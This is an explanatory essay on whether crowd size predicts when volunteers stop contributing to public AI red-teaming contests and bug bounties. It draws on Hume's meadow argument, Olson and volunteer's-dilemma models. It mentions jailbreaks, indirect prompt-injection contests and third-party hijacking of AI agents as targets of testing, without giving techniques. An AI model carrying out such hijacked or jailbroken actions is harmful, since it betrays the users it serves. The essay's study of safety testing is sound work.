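# Hume's meadow-draining argument and crowdsourced AI red-teaming: does group size predict when volunteers stop contributing?

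## How public red-teaming and bug bounties work

AI companies invite members of the public to attack their models and report what goes wrong. The question is whether the size of the crowd predicts when its members stop contributing. In 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a reason to expect that it does. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because the plan is too hard to coordinate and each person hopes the others will bear the burden.

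Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers can find and fix the faults. Much of it doesn't involve the public. Companies use their own staff, hire contractors, or use one AI model to attack another. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

Outsiders take part mainly through bug bounties and red-teaming contests. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, usually only the first person to report each one. A red-teaming contest is a time-limited public event in which people attack AI models for prizes, rank or recognition. Participants in both are volunteers in the loose sense that they join unasked and can leave at any time, whether or not a sponsor pays for successful work.

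Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, cite critics who find in-house teams too uniform and too attached to the developer's idea of harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adds, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers do, and that people competing against real models supply that change. Both are arguments for a large and varied crowd, the kind of group Hume thought could not work together.

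### From sign-up to payment

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules of a contest held in spring 2025 with money from the UK AI Security Institute and three AI developers. Each participant may register only once. Participants read a list of target behaviours, which are specific things the models ought not to do, and pick a model whose name the organiser has hidden. New targets arrive every week, so latecomers do not start hopelessly behind. Participants must write their attacks by hand and may not share successful ones until 30 days after the event, so they have no common plan to agree on.

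The participant then starts making attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a later contest on the same platform, distinguishes attempts from submissions. An attempt, or chat, is a single interaction in which the participant tries something and sees how the model responds, with no verdict. A submission is an attempt that she explicitly asks the organiser to judge. She can make many attempts before she submits one.

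Judging is mostly automatic. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program usually checked whether the model had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model scored its final reply against written criteria. Under the spring 2025 rules, a panel of AI judges would give an instant verdict, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts. A submission counts as a finding if the organiser accepts it as valid. A rejected submission earns nothing, but the participant can revise it and try again straight away.

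Volunteers who find a flaw may still not receive cash. Gray Swan paid only people whose prizes totaled at least $100, and carried smaller sums over to future competitions.

In a bug bounty, the same person searches in her own time, nobody records her attempts, and she writes a report when she finds something. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, describes the next steps in its *Post-Submission Guide*. An automatic message acknowledges the report. Analysts check it within about two to four business days, the organisation that owns the software then takes roughly another four to ten days to confirm the impact, and the money typically arrives about two weeks after submission. The fault is then repaired, and may be made public if the organisation consents. To qualify for payment, the fault must be within the programme's stated scope, reproducible by the analysts, and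 previously unknown.

That last condition produces the duplicate, a valid report of a fault that someone else reported first. The usual test is whether the repair for the earlier report would also have fixed the later one, as Anderson suggests in *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, a guide for the bounty platform Intigriti. Under the policy it posted in May 2026 for its own bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report it receives, and pays once for several faults with a single underlying cause. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, the organisation decides whether the second reporter can see the earlier report.

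Contests treat duplicate findings differently. Under the spring 2025 rules, two people who made the same model misbehave in the same way both scored, and only a repeat by the same person added no points. The second person to report a finding could miss a bonus for being first.

The two routes also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, and Anthropic asks people to report those by email. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for AI-specific safety problems, such as reliable ways for a third party to hijack a user's AI agent. It also excludes jailbreaks, some of which OpenAI handles in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. In those campaigns, the company decides how large the group is.

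### Four payment rules

Some exercises don't pay participants. In 2024 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran an online exercise with the US standards agency NIST that any US resident aged 18 or over could enter. Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers then chose the team for an in-person event from the top scorers. An exercise like this can offer a score, some experience and perhaps an invitation, but otherwise the organiser has to rely on curiosity or public spirit. Feffer and colleagues found instructions urging people to contribute to AI safety.

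A bounty for the first valid report rewards novelty and speed, not hours worked. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programmes, stress that no contract covers the researcher's time and that effort is only loosely linked to pay, which also depends on skill, luck and whether there is a fault to find. Google publishes maximum rewards by type and severity of fault, and its reviewers decide the actual amount. The strictest bounties guarantee payment only for complete success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to complete a five-part challenge. Later finishers had no claim to a reward, though the company could choose to make smaller awards for partial success.

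With a prize pool, the sponsor sets the total payout in advance and divides it by formula. The spring 2025 contest had a pool of $171,800. About half, $86,000, went by rank to the people with the most findings. Another $45,000 was divided equally among findings. In the organiser's example, if participants produce 3,000 findings, a $15,000 share of the pool pays $5 for each. With twice as many findings, each would earn $2.50. Another $25,800 funded milestone prizes of $300 for the first person to make a given model fail on every target in a weekly wave. The remainder rewarded people who caught models refusing harmless requests and paid $100 each to the first 50 newcomers to score. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, the several leaderboards were meant to encourage different strategies and levels of skill.

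A fixed fee pays red-teamers for their time rather than for what they find. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes contract work in which red-teamers are given a focus area and paid for completing projects within it. Contractors on a fixed fee don't risk working for nothing if there is little to find, but they also have less reason to push hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) raises a worse possibility, that red-teamers who work for the developer or hold shares in it may prefer not to find a fault that would delay a release. Contractors are not volunteers, so they serve mainly as a comparison.

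Money is rarely the only reward. The ten people with the most findings in the spring 2025 contest could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. HackerOne gives each researcher a reputation score, which starts at 100. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, researchers gain seven points for reporting a fault that the organisation goes on to fix and two for a duplicate of such a report, but lose five for an invalid report and ten for spam. A high score makes a researcher eligible for private bounties. If the score falls, HackerOne limits how many reports the researcher may file.

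### Why a safer model is partly a public good

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to produce it, and that one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a good can have one of these properties without the other. Anyone can fish the open sea, but one boat's catch leaves less for the next. A theatre can turn away people without tickets, even though one spectator does not use up the play.

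When a developer repairs a fault that a volunteer found in an AI model or a web browser, everyone who uses the product gets the repair, including the great majority who never tested anything, and one user's protection doesn't reduce another's. A user who spends an evening testing gives up her own time but gets only a small share of the extra safety. She therefore has a motive for free riding, which means enjoying a jointly produced benefit while leaving the work of producing it to others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same reasoning to companies. A developer pays for its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit, so it may do too little.

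The benefits of repairing a model are only partly public. A developer can charge for the model or refuse access to it, so for paying customers a repair is more like a theatre, which can turn people away, than a street lamp, which lights the road for everyone. The repair can still protect people who never use the model, such as the customers of a firm whose AI agent handles their records. The developer also gains a more reliable product, and the finder may gain a cheque, a rank or a job interview, none of which anyone else shares.

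A finding also doesn't make users safer until a developer acts on it, which the volunteer can't control and often can't check. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, and published only a small sample.

### What it means to stop contributing

A volunteer can sign up and never start, carry on but do less, or leave for good. People call all of these dropping out, and a record that captures one can miss the others.

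The natural measure of failure to start is the share of registered people who make at least one attempt. A contest has the list of registrations this requires, but an open bounty may have nothing comparable, because a person can look for faults for weeks before contacting the sponsor. Where signing up takes a minute, many people who never start probably had only a passing interest, so a low share is weak evidence that they were leaving the work to others.

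Measuring whether volunteers are doing less requires tracking the same people's attempts or hours over time. If two of ten participants make 50 attempts a week and the other eight make five each, the average is 14 and the total is 140. If the eight leave, the average rises to 50 although nobody is working harder, and the total falls to 100. Counting findings instead of attempts is even less reliable, because a person can work just as hard as before and find less once the easy faults are gone.

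Leaving for good is the hardest to establish because it requires waiting. A contest ends for everyone on the same day, so an analyst can detect a departure only when someone skips a later event they could have entered. A bounty may have no end date, and Wang and colleagues note that a fault can take months to find. Any period of silence that an analyst treats as proof of departure will therefore count some people who are still looking as having left.

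Some people also stop because the organiser stops them. A researcher whose HackerOne reputation has dropped files fewer reports partly because the platform allows her fewer. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The decision followed what the company called a significant rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Anyone who disappears from that part of the programme's records after that date may have been willing to continue.

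"Participant" therefore means different things in different published figures. Kennedy and colleagues use the word for people who enrolled, while Dziemian and colleagues use it for the people who made a set of recorded attempts. Wang and colleagues analyse data only on researchers whose reports led to a confirmed vulnerability, which leaves out anyone who tried, found nothing and gave up. These counts of registered, active and successful people cover different populations, and none of them is group size in Hume's sense, which is the number of people who *could* contribute. Nobody knows that number for a bounty open to the whole internet.

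The average contribution per person can vary widely depending on who is counted. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes an ordinary machine-learning competition about doctored texts in space operations. Twenty days after it started, the competition had more than 800 entrants, 265 participants and nearly 1,500 submissions, an average of fewer than two submissions per entrant but more than five per participant.

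## Hume's meadow argument, premise by premise

Hume makes the argument in two sentences of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, on page 538 of the 1978 edition. His premises, partly in his own words and spelling, are these:

1. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can easily "know each others mind".
2. Each sees that "the immediate consequence of his failing in his part" is the end of the whole project.
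3. A thousand people would find it difficult to "concert so complicated a design", that is, to settle on a joint plan.
4. They would find it "still more difficult" to carry the plan out.
5. Each of the thousand "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence" and would leave the whole burden to the others.

He concludes that agreement among a thousand is "very difficult, and indeed impossible".

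Hume joins the last two premises with the word "while", so the search for pretexts seems to be his reason for thinking the work is harder to do than to plan. That leaves two obstacles, and he then refers to "both these inconveniences". In modern terms, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coordination problems, in which people want the same outcome but miss it because they lack information, from collective action problems, in which their interests conflict. The meadow owners face both, but another group might face only one, so it helps to work out each separately. The figures below are only illustrations, since Hume gives none.

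### Coordination in numbers

Suppose all the owners want the meadow drained and none tries to shirk, but each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the plan, falling ill or turning up on the wrong day. If the job needs everyone and the mishaps are independent, two neighbours succeed 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). A thousand people succeed about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), or roughly once in 23,000 tries. To do as well as the two neighbours, each of the thousand would have to be 99.998% reliable.

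The result depends heavily on the job needing everyone. If any 980 of the thousand could finish the drain, the same fallible people would succeed more than 99% of the time. Large groups have this trouble when their members' tasks depend on one another, which is hardly the case when people look for faults in an AI model. One person can find a fault while the other 999 do nothing. The organiser has already done the planning, so Hume's worry about agreeing on a plan hardly applies to these volunteers, though his worry about people shifting the burden onto others may apply more.

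### Free riding in numbers

Now suppose that everyone is perfectly reliable, a drained meadow is worth 80 to each owner, and each owner's share of the work costs him 50. With two neighbours, if one stays at home, the other gives up and neither gains anything. Each is therefore 30 better off working than staying at home. Because each is pivotal, meaning that the project fails without his contribution, he will dig even if he feels no kindness towards the other and has made no promise.

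Suppose there are a thousand owners and each person's digging drains a thousandth of the meadow. A man who stays at home loses 0.08 but saves 50, so he gains 49.92 however many of the others turn up. The same is true for every other owner. If they all stay at home, each ends up with nothing, when each would have been 30 better off if all had dug.

Those examples differ in both the number of owners and whether the project needs all of them. The table separates these two factors and shows what an owner gains by working instead of staying at home, if everyone else works.

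| | The project fails unless everyone works | Each person's work drains an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Two owners | gains 30 | loses 10 |
| A thousand owners | gains 30 | loses 49.92 |

With these figures, whether an owner works depends on whether he is pivotal, not on group size. Two owners who each drain half the meadow would each get back only 40 for work that costs 50, so even they would stay at home. Size can matter by itself if the work costs less. At a cost of 30, an owner who drained half the meadow would gain 10 by working, while one who drained a thousandth would lose almost the full 30. But Hume didn't rest his case for the two neighbours on their small number alone. He added that each can see the project will collapse if he defaults, which is likely but not guaranteed in a small group.

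The result in the table's bottom left cell would not hold in practice. If the project needs all thousand owners and each is 99% reliable, the chance that the other 999 all turn up is again about 0.004%. An owner would be spending 50 for an expected return of about 0.0035. The work is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance that it decides the result is above 62.5% (50 divided by 80). So he stays at home because he expects the others to fail, whereas the free rider stays at home because he expects them to manage without him.

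The two men look alike from outside, and a contest's records would show each as registered with no attempts. The meadow stays wet in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when a group produces nothing there is "a free rider problem but no free riding", since there is no benefit to take. Hume's thousand owners are in that position, but most users of an AI model can benefit from testing that other people are already doing.

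### The argument's place in Hume's account of government

Hume's meadow passage, which isn't about volunteers, comes near the end of a section on the origin of government, where he asks why people break rules of justice that they know to be in their interest. He answers that nearby things move people more than distant ones, even when they know that the distant ones are worth more. In the sentence just before the meadow, he identifies this preference as the quality in human nature that causes the "more fatal errors in our conduct". He illustrates it with the meadow, where the trouble of digging comes now and the benefit of dry pasture comes next year. Between two neighbours, however, the penalty for shirking is as immediate as the digging, because the other man stops work at once.

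Since people can't change their natures, Hume thinks they have to change their situation. Ideally, doing one's part would be everybody's nearest interest. He calls that impracticable for all mankind but possible for a few, the magistrates, who are content with their place in society and gain directly when the public does well. Magistrates "need consult no body but themselves" to form a plan, so they avoid the coordination problem. They can also force others to do their share. Hume credits this arrangement with bridges, harbours, ramparts, canals, fleets and armies.

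Not all of those are public goods. Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, points out that ramparts, fleets and armies are standard examples, but tolls could pay for a bridge and charges on shipping for a harbour. Hume later gave public works less prominence. In his essay *Of the Origin of Government*, which shares its title with the section of the *Treatise*, he describes the whole apparatus of the state as having ultimately no purpose "but the distribution of justice".

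The remedy also raises the question of how a thousand people who can't agree to drain a meadow could agree on magistrates. Hume replies that people judge well about things that are still far off, so someone who can't resist temptation today may gladly accept a restraint that begins next year. That explains why people might welcome a government, but in his later essays Hume held that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation, as the Fraser Institute's *The Origins of Government and the Social Contract* recounts.

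A company that pays for findings avoids the puzzle because it appoints itself. Like Hume's magistrates, it makes the plan alone and has a direct interest in the result, since it wants to hear about a fault before a criminal uses it. But a magistrate can order a thousand owners to dig or tax them to hire diggers, whereas the company can only offer payment and wait to see who accepts. In a small way, the offer gives a large number of people a near interest in a common benefit, which Hume thought impracticable. That interest is uncertain, though, because volunteers are usually paid only if they find something.

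Sponsors also fall short of Hume's standard for judges. He wanted magistrates to be "indifferent persons", meaning impartial, and he expected them to settle disputes more fairly than the parties would. A developer that rules on reports about its own product, and pays for the valid ones, is a party to the dispute. An outside organiser with a fixed prize pool comes closer to Hume's standard.

### The two farmers and the sensible knave

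Readers sometimes confuse the meadow with two other cases in Hume, which have different causes. One comes earlier in the *Treatise*, at 3.2.5. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second won't rely on the other's gratitude, so neither helps, and both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security".

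The farmers fail to cooperate even though there are only two of them because, unlike the meadow's owners, they lack a partner who can retaliate in time. Once the first farmer's corn is in the barn, he has nothing to lose by staying at home the next day, unless he wants help again the following year. Hume's remedy is that people learn to return a service because they want the exchange to continue, and a promise exposes anyone who breaks it to "the penalty of never being trusted again".

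Bug bounties have a version of this problem. A researcher submits her report before the company decides what it is worth. If she thinks the company has cheated her, she may never report to it again. Her reason would be the same however many rivals she had, so the size of the crowd would not explain her departure.

The "sensible knave" appears in Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thinks honesty is a good general policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it would be "a little difficult to find any" that would convince him. The knave exploits a practice that other people already keep up, while the meadow's owners have not yet started one. According to Barry, he also acts under existing laws, so he has to weigh the chance of punishment, which nobody risks by declining to dig. His reasoning depends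 on whether he will be caught, which a crowd may make less likely, but Hume doesn't present him as a problem of group size.

### Did Hume have a theory of group size?

In an earlier entry on free riding for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote that Hume "grasps the generality of the problem clearly", and credited the economist Mancur Olson with the first general analysis of it, in 1965. Hardin treats collective action as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. Taylor is a little more cautious in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, calling Hume's recognition of the effects of size "a partial anticipation" of Olson.

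Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, disputed that kind of lineage in *Free Riding* (2008). Amadae explains in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding* that Tuck separates two arguments that other writers had merged. He accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is "extremely old", but he thinks Olson's argument is new. Olson claimed that one person's contribution to a large project is too small to make any noticeable difference, so contributing is irrational even for someone who wants the project to succeed. In Tuck's view, this idea "was not one that had yet fully occurred to anyone" before Olson. Runciman, in *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, lists Hume among the philosophers who, on Tuck's account, thought that people usually have good reason to cooperate, and that when they fail to, it is because they prefer quick gratification to their own long-term good.

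Much in Hume's text supports Tuck. Hume offers the meadow as an example of short-sightedness, and a few lines later he writes that the failure of any one part is connected with the failure of the whole, "tho' not immediately". Someone who believed that a single absence did almost no harm would be unlikely to put it that way. On this reading, a thousand owners differ from two because the damage comes later and is harder to see. The figure of 0.08 comes from the modern argument, and Hume gives nothing like it. The word "pretext" also suggests a man making excuses for something he knows to be foolish, although the excuses might equally be meant for his neighbours.

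Hardin is still right that Hume contrasts two people with a thousand and describes each of the thousand as trying to leave the work to the others. Barry disagrees with Hardin about how much of Hume's social theory rests on coordination, but he also reads Hume as holding that societies above some small size need a state to solve many-person dilemmas. Hume doesn't treat size as the only cause, however. In the next section of the *Treatise*, he allows that people can live for a long time without government where they own little worth taking, and he thinks they can't keep the rules unaided in "large and polish'd societies."

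Tuck also aimed to show that joining in is often rational. Runciman illustrates Tuck's argument with a lifeboat that takes six people to lift. All six cause it to rise, not just the last to arrive. Tuck proposes that people treat large projects as having some such threshold, even a vague one, and that each person whose effort helps to reach it has done something effective. *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* replies that having an effect isn't enough to make an act rational. In the meadow, for instance, a man who drains his thousandth part does bring about a gain of 0.08 for himself, but draining it costs him 50.

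The same figures show that free riding doesn't depend on contributions being negligible. One man's digging is worth 0.08 to each of a thousand owners, or 80 in all, more than the 50 it costs. The group would gain from his work, but he has a reason to withhold it because his own share of the benefit is only 0.08. Brennan (2015), in *Olson and imperceptible differences*, finds it plausible that Olson confused the smallness of a contribution with the gap between its cost and the contributor's own benefit.

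The forecast depends on how we read Hume. If his owners are short-sighted, bringing the benefit nearer should help in a group of any size, and patient people should cooperate even in large groups. If the owners are making the modern free-rider calculation, even a perfectly patient owner won't help drain the meadow.

### From failing to start to stopping

On either reading, Hume explains why a large project never starts, but not why somebody who has been digging for a week stops. Suppose the work takes ten days and costs each owner 5 a day. For either of the two neighbours, the case for working gets stronger as he goes on, and by the last morning he has only 5 left to spend and 80 to gain. One of the thousand owners saves 5 by missing a day and loses 0.008. Those figures are the same on the first, fifth and tenth days, so if he were going to stay home because of them, he would have done so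 from the start.

Volunteers who join had some motive, perhaps a prize, curiosity or public spirit, that outweighed Hume's reason for leaving the work to others. Predicting when they will leave requires a further premise about what changes after they join. Group size can predict when they will leave only if it affects that change.

Hume offers two suggestions of his own earlier in the section on government. One is that resolutions weaken. A person planning a year ahead sincerely prefers the greater good, but "on my nearer approach" the immediate inconvenience begins to count. That could explain why some people sign up for a contest and never begin. It would also apply to someone working alone, so it doesn't depend on group size.

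Hume's other suggestion is that rule-breaking spreads by example. It invites imitation, he writes, and also gives others a new reason to break the rules, since an honest man among cheats becomes the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity. Hume is discussing justice here, but if the point carries over to volunteers, departures would spread wherever people could see one another leave. It isn't obvious whether they would spread faster in a large group, where there are more departures to notice but each is a smaller part of the whole.

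Volunteers may also learn how large the group is only after joining. A volunteer who thought she was one of a handful may decide she isn't needed when she learns that thousands are taking part. Another, who had feared the project would fail for lack of people, could be encouraged by the same news. Group size would then affect the two in opposite ways, and the average effect might be zero.

Thresholds give the clearest link between group size and when people stop contributing. Runciman reports that even on Tuck's view, some people will drop out of a project already under way once they think its success is secure. A bigger group would normally reach that point sooner, so its members would stop earlier, after doing less work each. This fits red-teaming less well than draining a meadow, because a drain is finished at some point, while nobody can tell when a model has no faults left.

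To test any of these additions, an analyst needs to know what volunteers could see when deciding whether to continue, such as how many others were active, whether people were leaving, and how nearly finished the work seemed. A finding that people leave larger contests sooner would fit several of these additions. It would also fit explanations that don't involve leaving the burden to others, such as smaller chances of a prize or a shortage of easy faults.

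## What theory says about group size when nobody is paid

Mancur Olson presented his theory of small and large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He quoted Hume's meadow passage in a footnote but called Hume's argument somewhat different from his own. Olson starts from the share of the benefit that each member receives, and he does not rely on people being short-sighted or their plans being muddled.

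Suppose the households in a street could win a $100,000 tax rebate by hiring a lobbyist for $5,000. If ten households split the rebate, each gets $10,000, so any one of them would gain by paying the lobbyist alone. If a hundred split it, each gets $1,000, so none would. Olson called the ten-household group "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay the whole bill, but members notice when somebody stops paying, so the group may or may not provide the benefit. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices when one member stops paying. Olson held that it will provide nothing unless someone coerces its members or offers them a selective incentive, a private reward that goes only to those who contribute. He added that larger groups also cost more to organise.

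*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes Olson's conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This could mean that a larger group falls further short of the ideal amount of a collective good, or that it gets less of the good in absolute terms. Olson believed both, and most of the later debate is about the absolute amount.

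### Goods that sharing does not use up

The street had a fixed sum to divide, so each new household reduced the others' shares. Suppose instead that the law gave every household $10,000, however many qualified, and the lobbyist still cost $5,000. In a street of a hundred households, each would receive only 1% of the total benefit, but any one of them would still come out $5,000 ahead if it paid for the lobbyist alone.

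Such a good has jointness of supply, meaning it costs the same to provide however many people enjoy it. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson's thesis is clearly correct only where jointness is absent. They had to contrive an example of a good without it, using a university department whose members must share every computer terminal. They calculate that a professor in a department of ten would buy a $500 terminal only if she valued full computer access at more than $5,000, a threshold that rises to $50,000 in a department of a hundred.

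A repair to an AI model is close to the opposite extreme, because finding the fault takes an evening whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Olson knew that a large group might get a good if one member could provide it with little enough effort or money. He dismissed the case as empirically trivial because he assumed that what large groups want takes more effort or money than any single member's gain would justify. That assumption is plausible if the testing takes a month, but less so if it takes an hour.

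Chamberlin (1974) found in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* that total provision rises with group size for "inclusive" goods, which newcomers can enjoy without taking anything from existing members, and falls for "exclusive" ones. The result for inclusive goods depends on how people react to one another's work. Suppose someone would do 10 hours of testing alone, but cuts back by half an hour for every hour that others put in. Two such people would do 6.7 hours each, ten would do 1.8 hours each, and a thousand would do just over a minute each. The total would rise from 10 hours to 13, then 18, then almost 20, where it levels off.

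If each person instead cut back by a full hour for every hour the others worked, the total would stay at 10 hours in a group of any size. Chamberlin notes that this is the only reaction Olson considered. So even on Olson's assumption, the supply of an inclusive good doesn't shrink as the group grows. It does fall further below the ideal amount, because 10 hours of testing now protects a thousand people instead of one. The economist Hal Varian finds the same pattern for computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, where the total effort of identical users stays constant as their number grows, while the ideal amount increases.

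Esteban and Ray add that each additional hour of effort is usually harder on a person than the last. An hour of testing after dinner is easy, but a sixth hour means losing sleep. A large group can spread the work over many people's easy first hours. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort. When the burden of effort rises faster than the square of the effort, a larger group is more likely to win even if its members must divide a fixed prize. For example, suppose the burden rises with the cube of effort and the group is small compared with its rivals. If its membership quadruples, each member's share of the prize falls to a quarter of what it was and each works about half as hard, so total effort roughly doubles.

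Olson's result is certain to hold for groups of every size only if each extra hour is no harder to give than the last and members divide the whole prize among themselves. But effort per member falls as the group grows in all of Esteban and Ray's cases, including those where the larger group does better. Unpaid red-teamers aren't competing with another group for a prize, so the model fits them only loosely. The point about time still applies, because their hours are also limited.

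### Who still gives in a very large group

In those calculations, everyone in a group has the same tastes. When tastes differ, a fall in the average contribution may mean that most people have stopped and a few have carried on. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), James Andreoni found that if people give only because they want the good to exist, the fraction who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows.

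Zhang and Zhu (2007) set out a simple model in *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute*. Contributing takes everyone the same effort, and each contribution improves the good by less than the one before. People stop joining when the next improvement would be worth less to them than the effort. If that point comes after 20 contributors, the 20 keenest people contribute whether the group has a hundred members or ten thousand. In Varian's more extreme model, the person with the most to gain relative to the effort required does all the work. His systems become more reliable as the crowd grows, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy.

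Andreoni doubted the model because his result does not match what people observe about charity, and he concluded that people must have other motives for giving. One may be the "warm glow" of contributing to a good cause. Zhang and Zhu find that this glow increases the number of contributors in their model, but the fraction who contribute still falls to zero as the group grows, because they assume the glow is worth less than what a contributor gives up. A tester who enjoys the puzzle enough to make up for her lost evening does not fit that assumption and would carry on in a group of any size. Zhang and Zhu also consider people who value an audience. If that motive is strong enough, a larger group raises the proportion who contribute, since each contribution reaches more people.

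Larger groups also contain more people who will give unusually large amounts. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users pooling money for a $125 program. If everyone will give exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If the amounts vary around an average of $5, the 20 most generous people can cover the price in a group of 100, the top 17 in a group of 1,000, and the top 16 in a group of 10,000. The example leaves out free riding because it fixes in advance what each person will give, so nobody holds back in the hope that someone richer will pay.

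### When one finder is enough

Draining a meadow takes the combined digging of many people, while one person is enough to find a fault. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) separated goods by how individual efforts combine. The smallest contribution determines the quality of a weakest-link good, and the largest determines the quality of a best-shot good. A chain is a weakest-link good, as is a meadow that stays wet unless every owner digs. He found that underprovision is milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods that add contributions together.

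Finding any one fault is a best-shot good. The model's overall safety is closer to a sum, because it depends on how many different faults people find. A crowd can therefore do useful work even when several members look for the same one.

With best-shot goods, the chance that enough people turn up also rises with group size instead of falling. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay to connect a whole site to an international network. A site with 10 users then has about a 10% chance of getting connected, a site with 100 has about a 60% chance, and a site with 1,000 is almost certain to be connected. The largest site's chance of failure is 0.004%, the same as the chance of success for the thousand diggers who all had to appear.

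But the willing user may wait for somebody else to act. Oliver and Marwell acknowledge this when they discuss reporting a power cut. Many people leave the call to their neighbours, and a smaller proportion may call in a large area, yet someone nearly always does. Diekmann (1985) modelled this waiting in a game he called the *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of *n* people receives a benefit *b* if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer gives up *c*, which is less than *b*. They all decide at once. Volunteering is a person's best choice only if nobody else does it.

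The group could solve the problem by naming one person to do the job, but strangers may have no way to choose her, which is a mild form of Hume's coordination obstacle. Suppose instead that everyone volunteers with the same probability *p*. For this to be stable, each person must do equally well by volunteering and by holding back. A volunteer gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who holds back gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people all hold back too, so

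*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)].

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each person therefore volunteers with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the probability that nobody volunteers is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table gives the results for *c*/*b* = 0.1.

| People | Chance that each volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
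| 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 2.3 | 10% |

Each person in the group of a thousand is about 400 times less likely to volunteer than each person in the pair, but the larger group still gets the job done nine times in ten. The chance of failure never rises above *c*/*b*, here 10%, however many people join. On average, slightly more people volunteer from the thousand than from the pair. The thousand fail more often because the number of volunteers varies more, and is sometimes five and sometimes zero.

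Whether total effort rises or falls with group size depends on the cost of volunteering. If that cost is half the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 25% with two people to 50% with a thousand, and the average number of volunteers falls from 1 to 0.7.

Diekmann's volunteer always succeeds, but a red-teamer can search all evening and find nothing. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), which applies similar reasoning to voters gathering information, points out that when more effort only improves the odds, a larger group may be either more or less likely to succeed. For example, if the cost is still a tenth of the benefit but each searcher has only a one-in-five chance of finding the fault, two people would both search and miss it 64% of the time. Four would also all search, and would miss it 41% of the time. With ten people, each searches with probability 0.37 and the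 group misses the fault 46% of the time. A group of a thousand misses it 50% of the time. Extra searchers help at first because any one of them may fail, but beyond four, people hold back enough to cancel the gain.

Other changes to the game can overturn the prediction that large groups fail more often. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that people somewhat dislike not knowing the odds. In larger groups in her model, some people always volunteer, others never do, and the job is certain to get done. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer. When that cost is low enough, a larger group may be more likely to succeed.

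### Cooperation that rises and then falls

In all these models people decide once, so nobody starts and later stops. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) let the same people decide repeatedly in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*. In each period, chance determines which members are able to contribute, and one contribution is enough. The contributor gives up more than she gains from it, so nobody would contribute in a single round. In the repeated game, members contribute because they know that if a period passes without a contribution, everyone will stop, either for a while or for good.

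A member who has something to contribute may be tempted to keep quiet. If nobody else can contribute, her silence will end the cooperation she relies on in periods when she has nothing to offer. Adding members makes it more likely that someone will cover for her, which strengthens the temptation. It also makes cooperation more valuable to her, because more people will be there to help later. If the effort of contributing falls within a certain range, the added value outweighs the added temptation in small groups but not in large ones, so cooperation becomes easier and then harder to sustain as the group grows.

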